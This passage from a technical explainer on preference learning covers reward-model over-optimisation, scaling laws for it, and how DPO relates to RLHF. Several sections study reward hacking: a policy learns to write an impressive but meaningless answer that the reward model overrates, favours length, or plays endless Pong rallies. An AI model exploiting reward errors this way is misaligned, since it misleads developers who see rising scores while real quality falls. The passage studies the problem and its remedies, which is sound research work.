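Success under the changed rule peaked early in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then declined, while success under the original rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered about three quarters of the success Llama had lost under the changed rule and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, but it somewhat reduced performance under the original rule. Neither model exceeded its earlier peak, and reinforcement learning couldn't reverse the decline when SFT had gone on for too long.

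Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities that SFT had weakened. If so, a developer who compares it only with the final SFT model will overestimate what it adds, because stopping SFT earlier would have given much of the same benefit with less training. However, the study covers only two models and one game, with success rates below 20% throughout. It doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can outperform the best SFT model on other tasks, as it did on summaries.

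The result also differs from the sceptic's argument about exposure bias, because here reinforcement learning repairs damage from training too long on a narrow set of examples rather than errors that build up within an answer. Either kind of repair can make RLHF look better than SFT without the policy learning to write anything new.

### When the reward model is wrong

The same reweighting that makes A common can also make a bad answer common. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 3, while still giving A a 2 and B a 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy under the learned reward writes C 92% of the time. Its average learned reward is 2.89, but its average true reward is 0.12, far below the human writers' average of 0.80.

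Developers would probably notice that error, because C is common and people would often compare it with A and B. Errors on rare answers are more dangerous. Suppose the reference model also writes a fourth answer, D, 0.1% of the time (taken from C's share). D sounds impressive but means nothing, so its true reward is 0. The reward model was trained on almost no answers like it and scores it 3. Its scores for the other answers are correct.

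| Policy | Share of D | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.7% | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 4% | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 33% | 2.26 | 1.27 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 99.5% | 3.00 | 0.01 |

Light training makes A more common and improves the true reward. Heavier training leads to over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising, but mostly because the model produces D. A developer who watched only the learned reward would see steady progress.

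Stiennon and colleagues observed the same pattern with real people. They trained policies against an early reward model with penalties of different strengths, then asked labellers to compare the summaries with the posters' own. As the penalty weakened, quality rose and then fell. With the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### Measuring over-optimisation

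Human labels are too expensive for a detailed study of these curves, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters that served as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to those labels. Finally, they trained policies against the smaller models and measured the policies' gold scores.

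The gold score rose and then fell, following simple formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let $a$ and $b$ be constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n sampling, with $n$ answers to choose from, and for reinforcement learning, the gains in gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

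The constant $a$ describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $b$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where the gain is $a^2/(4b)$. Halving $b$ therefore doubles the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

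Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so policies could train against them for longer before the true reward fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started with a higher true reward, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

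More surprisingly, the KL penalty didn't change the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It made training settle at a shorter distance, which has the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method isn't safe for the other.

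Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this with a simple model in which the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with spread $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

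$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. A KL divergence of $K$ is roughly enough to pick the best of $e^K$ answers. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. Increasing $K$ beyond what the data support adds risk but no achievable gain. Ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing $K$ by only about 2.3.

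Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the predicted form, $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80% and $M$ 57%. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this test can't really separate it from the prediction. Under either form, each further improvement takes many times more data. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

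Both studies used a model as the ground truth, so they measure how a learned reward departs from its labels but not how those labels depart from what people want. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected sampled answers instead of running reinforcement learning.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons kept out of training. In the example with D, nearly all such pairs would contain only A, B and C, and the reward model would rank more than 99% of pairs of different answers correctly. Yet training against it with $\beta=0.1$ gives very bad results.

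The test averages over answers from the policies that supplied the data, while training cares about answers from the new policy. For any policy that writes only answers the reference model can write,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r - r\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\big(\hat r - r\big)\right].$$

The ratio magnifies the errors on answers that training has made more common. D's score is 3 too high, which adds only 0.003 to the reference model's average score. With $\beta=0.25$, the policy writes D 330 times as often, so the same error adds 0.99 to its average score. Training increases the ratio most where the learned reward is highest, so it favours overrated answers over underrated ones.

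This doesn't happen with every kind of error. Gao and colleagues consider a learned reward equal to the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected true reward of an answer with learned reward $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat x] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\;\hat x.$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, an answer that scores 2 is worth 1 on average. The gain is smaller than the score suggests, but choosing higher-scoring answers never lowers the true reward on average, so this noise can't explain the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. They think the main cause is that training moves the policy away from the answers the reward model learned from. For instance, longer answers may always be better within the training data, so the reward model learns to favour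 length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

Theoretical results confirm that fitting the data well doesn't guarantee a good policy. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Banghua Zhu and others, which covers rewards that are weighted sums of features. The fitted reward approaches the true one as data accumulate, but a policy that maximises it can still fail. A policy that maximises a cautious, lower estimate of the reward succeeds if the data cover the relevant answers well enough. They also cite a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and others on "unhackable" learned rewards, meaning those that never increase while the true reward decreases. Apart from trivial cases, this requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which no test on held-out pairs could establish.

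### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising in time, either with a KL penalty or by ending training early. This limits the damage but doesn't improve the reward model, and it also limits the gain. In the example with D, stopping at $\beta=0.5$ gives a true reward of 1.45, well below the 2 that always writing A would give. Developers also need a way to tell when to stop, such as asking people to judge samples during training.

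Fresh comparisons address the cause, because once the policy starts to write D, people can compare D with the other answers and the next reward model will learn that D is bad. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

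Gao and colleagues estimated how much repeatedly collecting comparisons could help. If developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$. Four rounds would add about $1.4\,b\,d$. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three models score A, B and C correctly, but give D scores of 3, 0 and 0. Their average for D is 1, and with $\beta=0.25$ the policy then writes D about 0.02% of the time instead of 33%. Using the lowest of the three scores would be even more cautious, but it could penalise good answers that are unusual.

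An ensemble of reward models fails if all the models make the same mistake, which is likely when they learn from the same data. For example, Stiennon and colleagues found that reward models of both sizes they tested favoured longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. Aouad and colleagues list several studies in which ensembles or cautious estimates reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Jacob Eisenstein and others in 2023, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

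## Can the separate reward model be skipped?

Developers can skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with a single loss, and under ideal conditions it reaches the same policy as RLHF. That makes it hard to see what a separate reward model could add.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, solved for the reward as in the previous section:

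$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term contains a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term therefore cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

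The formula no longer contains the reward. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with $\pi$, the policy being trained, and minimises the negative logarithm of the resulting probability over the recorded choices. This is the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model, except that the policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, replaces the score.

The small example shows that nothing goes missing. With the writers as the reference model and $\beta=1$:

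| Answer | True reward | Reference model | Best policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 27.7% | 1.02 |
| B | 1 | 60% | 61.1% | 0.02 |
| C | 0 | 30% | 11.2% | −0.98 |

Every log ratio is 0.98 below the true reward, because $\log Z$ is 0.98 for this prompt. The log ratios of neighbouring answers still differ by 1, so the policy correctly predicts that people choose A over B 73% of the time.

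A DPO training step also looks familiar. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two implicit rewards, the gradient for one comparison is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. It gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and all pairs count equally. In practice, the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

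Writing the reward this way doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can fit. Theorem 1 of the same paper shows that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs only by a constant for each prompt. Comparisons don't determine that constant, and DPO in effect picks the one that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1.

The first experiments suggested that skipping the reward model did not make the summaries worse. On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with a reward model and PPO. Human judges also preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had up to 6 billion parameters, and the PPO results came from one implementation.

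### A policy can still favour the worse answer

The best policy in the table produces B more than twice as often as A, even though people prefer A. This is because the reference model produces B six times as often as A, and A's one-unit reward advantage at $\beta=1$ is too small to reverse that.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, regard this as a flaw in DPO's derivation. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue equivalent objectives only if, for every comparison,

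$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

For A and B the left side is −1.79 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. But RLHF's best policy has the same 28%, 61% and 11%, and Yang and colleagues note that RLHF can favour the worse answer. For RLHF, they call this an optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. DPO makes the same trade-off when the data is perfect and the policy is flexible enough. Developers can therefore use the inequality to check when either method will put the preferred answer first, but not when the two methods agree. In the example, any $\beta$ below 0.56 puts the preferred answer first. Yang and colleagues instead add a constraint to the objective that pushes the policy to rank each pair as people did.

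### When both routes give the same policy

The derivation so far assumed perfect data, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two routes can agree on any set of comparisons, even a small or incomplete one.

Their Theorem 2.2 leaves out the reference model and rewards the policy for being random instead, by adding its entropy $\mathbb{H}(\pi)$ to the objective. Direct fitting then treats $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the score of an answer and finds the policy $\hat\pi$ that best explains the comparisons. The two-stage route fits a reward model $\hat r$ with the same loss. If both searches cover the same set of scoring functions, they must find the same one, so $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$. The reinforcement learning stage then maximises

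$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)] + \mathbb{H}(\pi) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

which is largest when $\pi=\hat\pi$. All that sampling and scoring leads back to the policy that direct fitting had already found. In the small example, with perfect data, both routes give A 67%, B 24% and C 9%.

Theorem 2.3 compares RLHF with DPO with the reference model included again. Both methods now multiply those percentages by the reference model's and rescale the results to sum to 100%, which again gives 28%, 61% and 11%.

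The theorems depend on these assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The reward model and the policy can express the same set of scoring functions | InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its policy |
| Every stage of training finds the best solution | Training a large network offers no such guarantee |
| Both routes fit the same comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss | Developers may train the reward model on a wider collection of data |
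| There is a single best solution | If nobody compared a certain answer, many scores for it fit equally well |
| For Theorem 2.3, the policy can express the best of all possible solutions, both with and without the reference model | A network can't represent every distribution over answers |

The theorems assume a single best solution mostly for convenience. Without that assumption, the two routes share a set of best solutions but may arrive at different ones. The theorems also don't require people to choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If raters disagree in ways that no score can capture, both routes fit the same wrong model and produce the same error.

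The first assumption is somewhat plausible because developers often start the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint. The reward model scores the finished answer once, while the policy's score is a sum over tokens, but both can in principle represent the same total scores.

### When one model is too limited

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare RLHF and DPO when the policy, the reward model or both are too limited to express what they need to. They assume unlimited data and perfect training, and judge a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage because RLHF optimises an incorrect reward. If both are too limited but can express the same rewards, the two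 methods perform equally well.

A limited policy hurts DPO because the policy also serves as the reward model. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that if the policy can't express the true reward, DPO finds the closest fit the policy can express. Which pairs people compare then affects the result, as it does for a reward model that can't fit people's choices.

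They give an example with three answers, worth 3, 2 and 1, which the reference model writes equally often. The policy has a single adjustable number. Turning it up multiplies the odds of the second-best answer against the worst by some factor, and divides the odds of the best answer against the worst by the same factor. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the second-best answer and the worst. DPO turns the number up to match those choices, which makes the best answer rarer. A separate reward model can learn all three rewards from the same comparisons, provided that people compared the best answer often enough to score it, and reinforcement learning then turns the number down. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for a large $\beta$, but the effect is easier to see with $\beta=1$:

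| Policy | Best answer | Second-best | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 |

In one example, DPO made the policy worse than the model it started from, even though the choices it was trained on followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. A language model has billions of parameters, so it is much less constrained than the policy in this example, and we can't infer from the example how often this happens in practice.

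### No new information from the reward model

A more general argument needs no assumptions about what each model can express. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, says that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. In RLHF the steps form a chain:

$$\text{people's preferences} \to \text{comparisons} \to \text{reward model} \to \text{scored samples}.$$

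Each step uses only the output of the previous step and inputs that carry no information about these people's preferences, such as random numbers. The reward model therefore can't contain more information about what people prefer than the comparisons did, and may contain less. Scoring new answers with it doesn't add any, because, as Swamy and colleagues put it, sampling from the policy can't create genuine human preferences.

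In the small example, once the comparisons have fixed the scores of A, B and C, further outputs from the policy don't change them. So we can calculate the best policy from the three scores and the reference model, without sampling. The same is true in principle of a language model, but the calculation would take too long to be practical.

Reinforcement learning can use extra prompts, as InstructGPT's did, but prompts show what users ask without showing which answers they prefer. Knowledge from pretraining also helps the reward model score answers that nobody compared, but a policy that starts from the same pretrained network has that knowledge too.

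The argument applies only when the reward model scores the policy's new answers, because asking people to compare them would provide new information.

### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

The same correspondence holds for demonstrations. If maximum-entropy IRL can use any reward function at all, its best fit reproduces the frequency of every answer exactly, so

$$r(x,y) = \log\pi_E(y\mid x) + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

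For the writers in the example, the rewards of A, B and C are −2.30, −0.51 and −1.20. Training a policy on these rewards with an entropy bonus recovers probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. A perfect SFT model would already have these probabilities without that training, so we can read SFT as IRL with an implicit reward.

The result depends on the reward being unrestricted. The model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers had only 22 weights, too few to match how often drivers took each route, so it couldn't just copy them.

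Sun shows that matching how often the writers reach each partial answer, rather than how often they give each whole answer, leads to a slightly different loss from SFT's. This loss gives earlier tokens more weight and may reduce compounding errors. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) reformulates one IRL method as the SFT loss plus a regulariser based on how estimated value changes from one step to the next. The regulariser adds complexity but can make answers better and more varied.

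### Self-play on demonstrations

Some methods try to get more out of demonstrations by contrasting them with the model's own answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. SPIN treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison and an answer from an earlier version of the model as the loser, then trains with a loss much like DPO's.

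Swamy and colleagues' Theorem 2.4 shows that a simplified version of SPIN is just SFT. In this version the losing answers come from the current policy, and the loss is the plain difference between the two implicit rewards, with no logistic function. The average training step raises the log-probability of the demonstrations and lowers that of the policy's own answers. But the second part averages to nothing:

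$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always add up to 1, so a policy can't lower the probabilities of all its answers at once in proportion to how often it gives them. The reference model's probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they also drop out. Only the SFT step remains, and this result needs no assumptions about the reward model, unlike the theorems about comparisons. The same cancellation applies to a lemma in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), where learning a reward from demonstrations gives a gradient of this form, with one human answer and one sample from the current model.

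The theorem doesn't cover the original SPIN, because SPIN uses the logistic loss and keeps its opponent fixed during each round. With SPIN, Chen and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter SFT model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, using only prompts and answers from the original SFT data. Further epochs of SFT added less than one point. SPIN still has the same target as SFT. Chen and colleagues prove that its training settles only when the model matches the distribution of the demonstrations, and they describe this as a ceiling on performance. The gain therefore suggests that SPIN got closer to that shared target than SFT had.

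### What DPO has to learn

Policies and rewards correspond neatly, but they can differ in how easy they are to learn. The difference appears when we look at an answer token by token.

Rafailov and colleagues show that a language model's logits, the numbers that set the probabilities of the next token, act as a Q-function, which gives the value of an action together with everything that may follow it. With $\beta=1$ and no reference model, the Q-value of adding token $a$ to the partial answer $s$ is

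$$Q(s,a) = \log\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

The answers from the discussion of potential shaping show how this works. One opens with a definition and continues with a clear explanation, for a total reward of 3. Another has the same opening and a vague explanation, for a total of 1. The last opens with a joke and is worth 2. For simplicity, treat each paragraph as one token. The openings then have the values

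$$Q(\text{definition}) = \log(e^3+e^1) \approx 3.13, \qquad Q(\text{joke}) = \log e^2 = 2,$$

so the best policy opens with the definition 76% of the time. After the definition, it continues with the clear explanation 88% of the time.

To calculate the first of these percentages, we had to add up everything that could follow each opening, which was quick with only three possible answers. In a real answer of 100 tokens, the value of the first token depends on more continuations than anyone could list, so reinforcement learning is used to approximate it.

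The rewards are easy to recover from the policy. The policy writes the definition and the clear explanation with probability $0.76\times0.88$, or about 67%, which has a logarithm of −0.41. The same calculation gives −2.41 for the vague answer and −1.41 for the joke. Adding 3.41 to each logarithm recovers the rewards of 3, 1 and 2.

Swamy and colleagues sum this up by saying the correspondence isn't "a two-way street". A reward model only has to score the finished answer, but DPO fits the logits, so it has to learn from the comparisons how promising every opening is, given what could follow. If people stopped liking clear explanations, a reward model would only need to lower the scores of answers that contain them. A policy would also have to open with the definition less often, before any explanation had appeared.

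Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality at the token level either, because its implicit per-token rewards can represent any reward function up to potential shaping. For each token, DPO learns a quantity like the optimal advantage in Knox and colleagues' work on regret.

Theorem 2.2 can hold even if a policy is harder to learn than a reward model. A perfect search would find the best policy however complicated it was, and learning a reward model first would lead to the same policy. So the theory predicts no gain from learning a reward first when both models can express the same functions. But when Swamy and colleagues tried to reproduce those conditions, using the same comparisons and the same starting network for both models, learning a reward model first usually produced better summaries.

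## Why does learning a reward first often work better than fitting the policy directly?

Learning a reward first often works better because what people want from an answer can be simpler than the behaviour that provides it. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to estimate the reward more accurately than the policy. A separate reward model can also score new answers the policy writes during training, so training isn't limited to the answers people compared. Researchers disagree about how much each of these reasons matters, and fitting the policy directly can still work better, especially when the reward model is poor.

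### A comparison with the data and optimiser held fixed

Swamy and colleagues measured the gap under conditions close to those where their theorems predict none. They used the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' work and Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They first applied SFT to each model, using about 117,000 human-written summaries. From that checkpoint, they used the same roughly 93,000 comparisons to train a policy with ordinary DPO and, separately, a reward model with a single new linear layer.

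RLHF would normally continue with PPO, but then the two routes would also differ in their optimiser, so the researchers used DPO for both. In their online version, the policy generates 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranks them. DPO then trains on new pairs, with the top summary as the preferred answer and the bottom one as the rejected answer, using the same settings and number of steps as before.

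GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries on 600 posts, and online DPO clearly beat ordinary DPO. The gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers repeated the experiment with smaller and smaller fractions of the human comparisons.

Extra training doesn't explain the advantage of learning a reward first. Running online DPO on a finished DPO policy worked better than a second pass of ordinary DPO with the same number of steps. The reward model could still improve the policy even though both had trained on exactly the same comparisons. A weak baseline doesn't explain the advantage either, because the researchers tuned ordinary DPO until it scored well above the results in earlier papers. Online DPO also did better on an objective that needs no judge and combines fit to the data with closeness to the reference model, which suggests it wasn't just exploiting GPT-4o's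 biases as a judge.

This procedure is only loosely "online", because the policy generated all its summaries in one batch before training began, instead of generating new ones as it changed.

### Coverage and the KL penalty

One explanation is that DPO controls the policy's distance from the reference model less well than RLHF does. RLHF measures its KL penalty on answers that the policy generates during training. DPO's loss also uses the reference model, but only on answers in the data set, so it doesn't directly limit the probability of other answers.

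In the small example with $\beta=1$, the best policy writes A, B and C about 28%, 61% and 11% of the time. Suppose there is also a meaningless answer, D, which the reference model never writes. If we multiply the policy's probabilities of A, B and C by 0.9 and give the remaining 10% to D, the differences between the log ratios of A, B and C stay the same, and so does the DPO loss. But the penalised objective falls to minus infinity, because the KL divergence is infinite when a policy sometimes writes an answer that the reference model never does.

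Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this problem into a formal difference between the two routes. Their analysis uses the idea of coverage, which measures how much more often a policy might write an answer than the reference model does. Global coverage requires a limit on this ratio for every possible policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{global}}.$$

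Local coverage requires a limit, $C_{\text{local}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This is weaker than global coverage, and $C_{\text{local}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{global}}$.

RLHF needs only local coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded, say between $-R$ and $R$. The final policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. Its average score can be at most $2R$ higher than the reference model's, so its own penalty can't exceed $2R$:

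$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le 2R.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers, the policy's shortfall is at most of order $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for RLHF and $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO, where the constants describe local and global coverage. Without global coverage, DPO can learn an almost perfect reward on those answers and still return a policy whose objective value is infinitely bad.

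A real language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability, so the global limit exists but may be extremely large. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local limit can be very large too. The result also depends on bounded scores, because RLHF would fail as well if the reward model gave D an unlimited score. Developers can keep scores bounded by clipping or normalising them.

The coverage argument also helps explain why DPO training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The lost probability has to go to other answers. This can be an improvement if the network has learned features that favour a better answer outside the data, but the probability can also go to a worse one.

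To test the explanation, the researchers added a KL penalty to DPO's loss, measured on fresh, unlabelled answers. On the same Reddit task, this method, called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and won more often.

| Model | Method | Win rate (GPT-4 judge) | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
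| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's, so better regularisation seems to explain only part of the gap. Swamy and colleagues agree that it contributes, but add that some methods do well without any explicit penalty and that both arms of their own experiment used the same regulariser. The second point is weaker than it looks, because DPO's regulariser acts only on the answers in the training data, and in the online arm those answers came from the model that the policy was supposed to stay close to.

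### Optimisation, data and generalisation

Experiments by Swamy and colleagues count against the idea that fitting a policy directly often works less well because it is a harder optimisation problem. The researchers used the same loss and optimiser for both routes, which rules out the simplest version of this idea. A subtler version is that redundant data can make a solution easier to find, just as a Sudoku is easier with more numbers filled in than it strictly needs. If so, more answers labelled by the reward model should help further, but the win rate barely changed when the researchers added the SFT prompts to the online stage, nearly tripling its training data.

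Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. The best public ones learn from broader collections than DPO policies usually do, and the Reddit comparisons include summaries from many policies. A test of this explanation used a narrower data set, in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. A round of online DPO still improved the ordinary DPO policy, so a reward model doesn't need varied data to be useful.

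But online DPO that started from the SFT model now only matched ordinary DPO. The researchers found this unsurprising, because the reward model was relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. Still, the tie suggests that much of the original gap came from the source of the answers. When the comparisons were already between the model's own summaries, learning a reward first gave no advantage in the first round.

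The remaining rival explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. To test it, the researchers compared three ways of scoring a summary, all trained from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons: an ordinary reward model, the policy's log-probability, and DPO's implicit reward, which is based on the log ratio of policy to reference model. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out choices best, and DPO's implicit reward predicted them worst. The order was the same when the researchers used each score to pick the best of many new summaries.

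Separate reward models generalised better in this experiment, but they already did better on familiar kinds of answers. That advantage also needs explaining, because it isn't obvious why changing how a network produces its score should make the score more accurate.

### A simple reward and a complicated policy

Swamy and colleagues suggest that learning a reward first often works better because of a generation–verification gap, meaning that checking a solution can be easier than producing one. For example, checking a completed Sudoku means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, while completing one can take a long search.

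In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is better than anything else, and a few successful routes may be enough to show this. A policy has to specify which way to turn in every square, so learning one directly from comparisons requires examples from the whole maze. Once the reward has been learned, reinforcement learning can work out the turns with no further human data.

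This is close to the classical argument for inverse reinforcement learning, but that argument assumes there are fewer possible rewards than possible policies. Here the same network represents both, so the argument needs another premise, that neural network training tends to find simple functions when they fit the data. A network trained on comparisons would then find a simple reward if one exists, even though it could represent complicated ones.

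The second stage searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while direct fitting searches among all policies. Theorem 3.1 in the same paper shows that restricting direct fitting to those policies would give the same result as RLHF, provided that reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy exactly. Nobody knows a convenient way to impose that restriction other than learning the reward first.

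This account is compatible with the argument that a reward model can't add information about people's preferences. Many policies fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well. Learning a reward first helps to choose among them because it in effect amounts to assuming that people want something simple. If that assumption is right, it leads to a better choice, just as a straight line is a better guess than a wild curve through the same few points when the underlying relationship is simple.

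The researchers found some support for the premise that judging summaries is relatively simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. These tests used best-of-n selection, so they don't show that a small reward model would remain reliable under reinforcement learning, where the policy has more opportunity to exploit its errors.

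A stronger test is to remove the generation-verification gap and see whether the advantage of learning a reward first disappears. The first experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries of at most five tokens, with GPT-4o writing and ranking the training examples. In this setting, a round of online DPO improved the DPO policy by at most about one percentage point.

They then made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. To compute this score exactly, a reward model would have to encode the reference for every post, and a policy that encoded the same references could just copy them. Online DPO didn't improve the score. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so the policy hadn't already reached its limit.

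Both results fit the account, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed set of comparisons covers a larger share of them, and the coverage argument also implies a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, nobody can work out the exact wording of the reference summary from the post, so the learned reward may have been too inaccurate to help.

The account also predicts that the gap will close with enough data, because the comparisons would eventually determine the policy everywhere. But the gap holds steady at 10 to 12 points. The researchers reply that summarisation would need far more comparisons than the data set contains. That may be true, but the prediction remains untested.

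The main experiments all use one summarisation task, with models small by current standards and GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers infer that the reward is simple from these results instead of measuring its simplicity directly. They suggest that studying the internal workings of reward models and policies could provide a direct measure.

### Judging without being able to write

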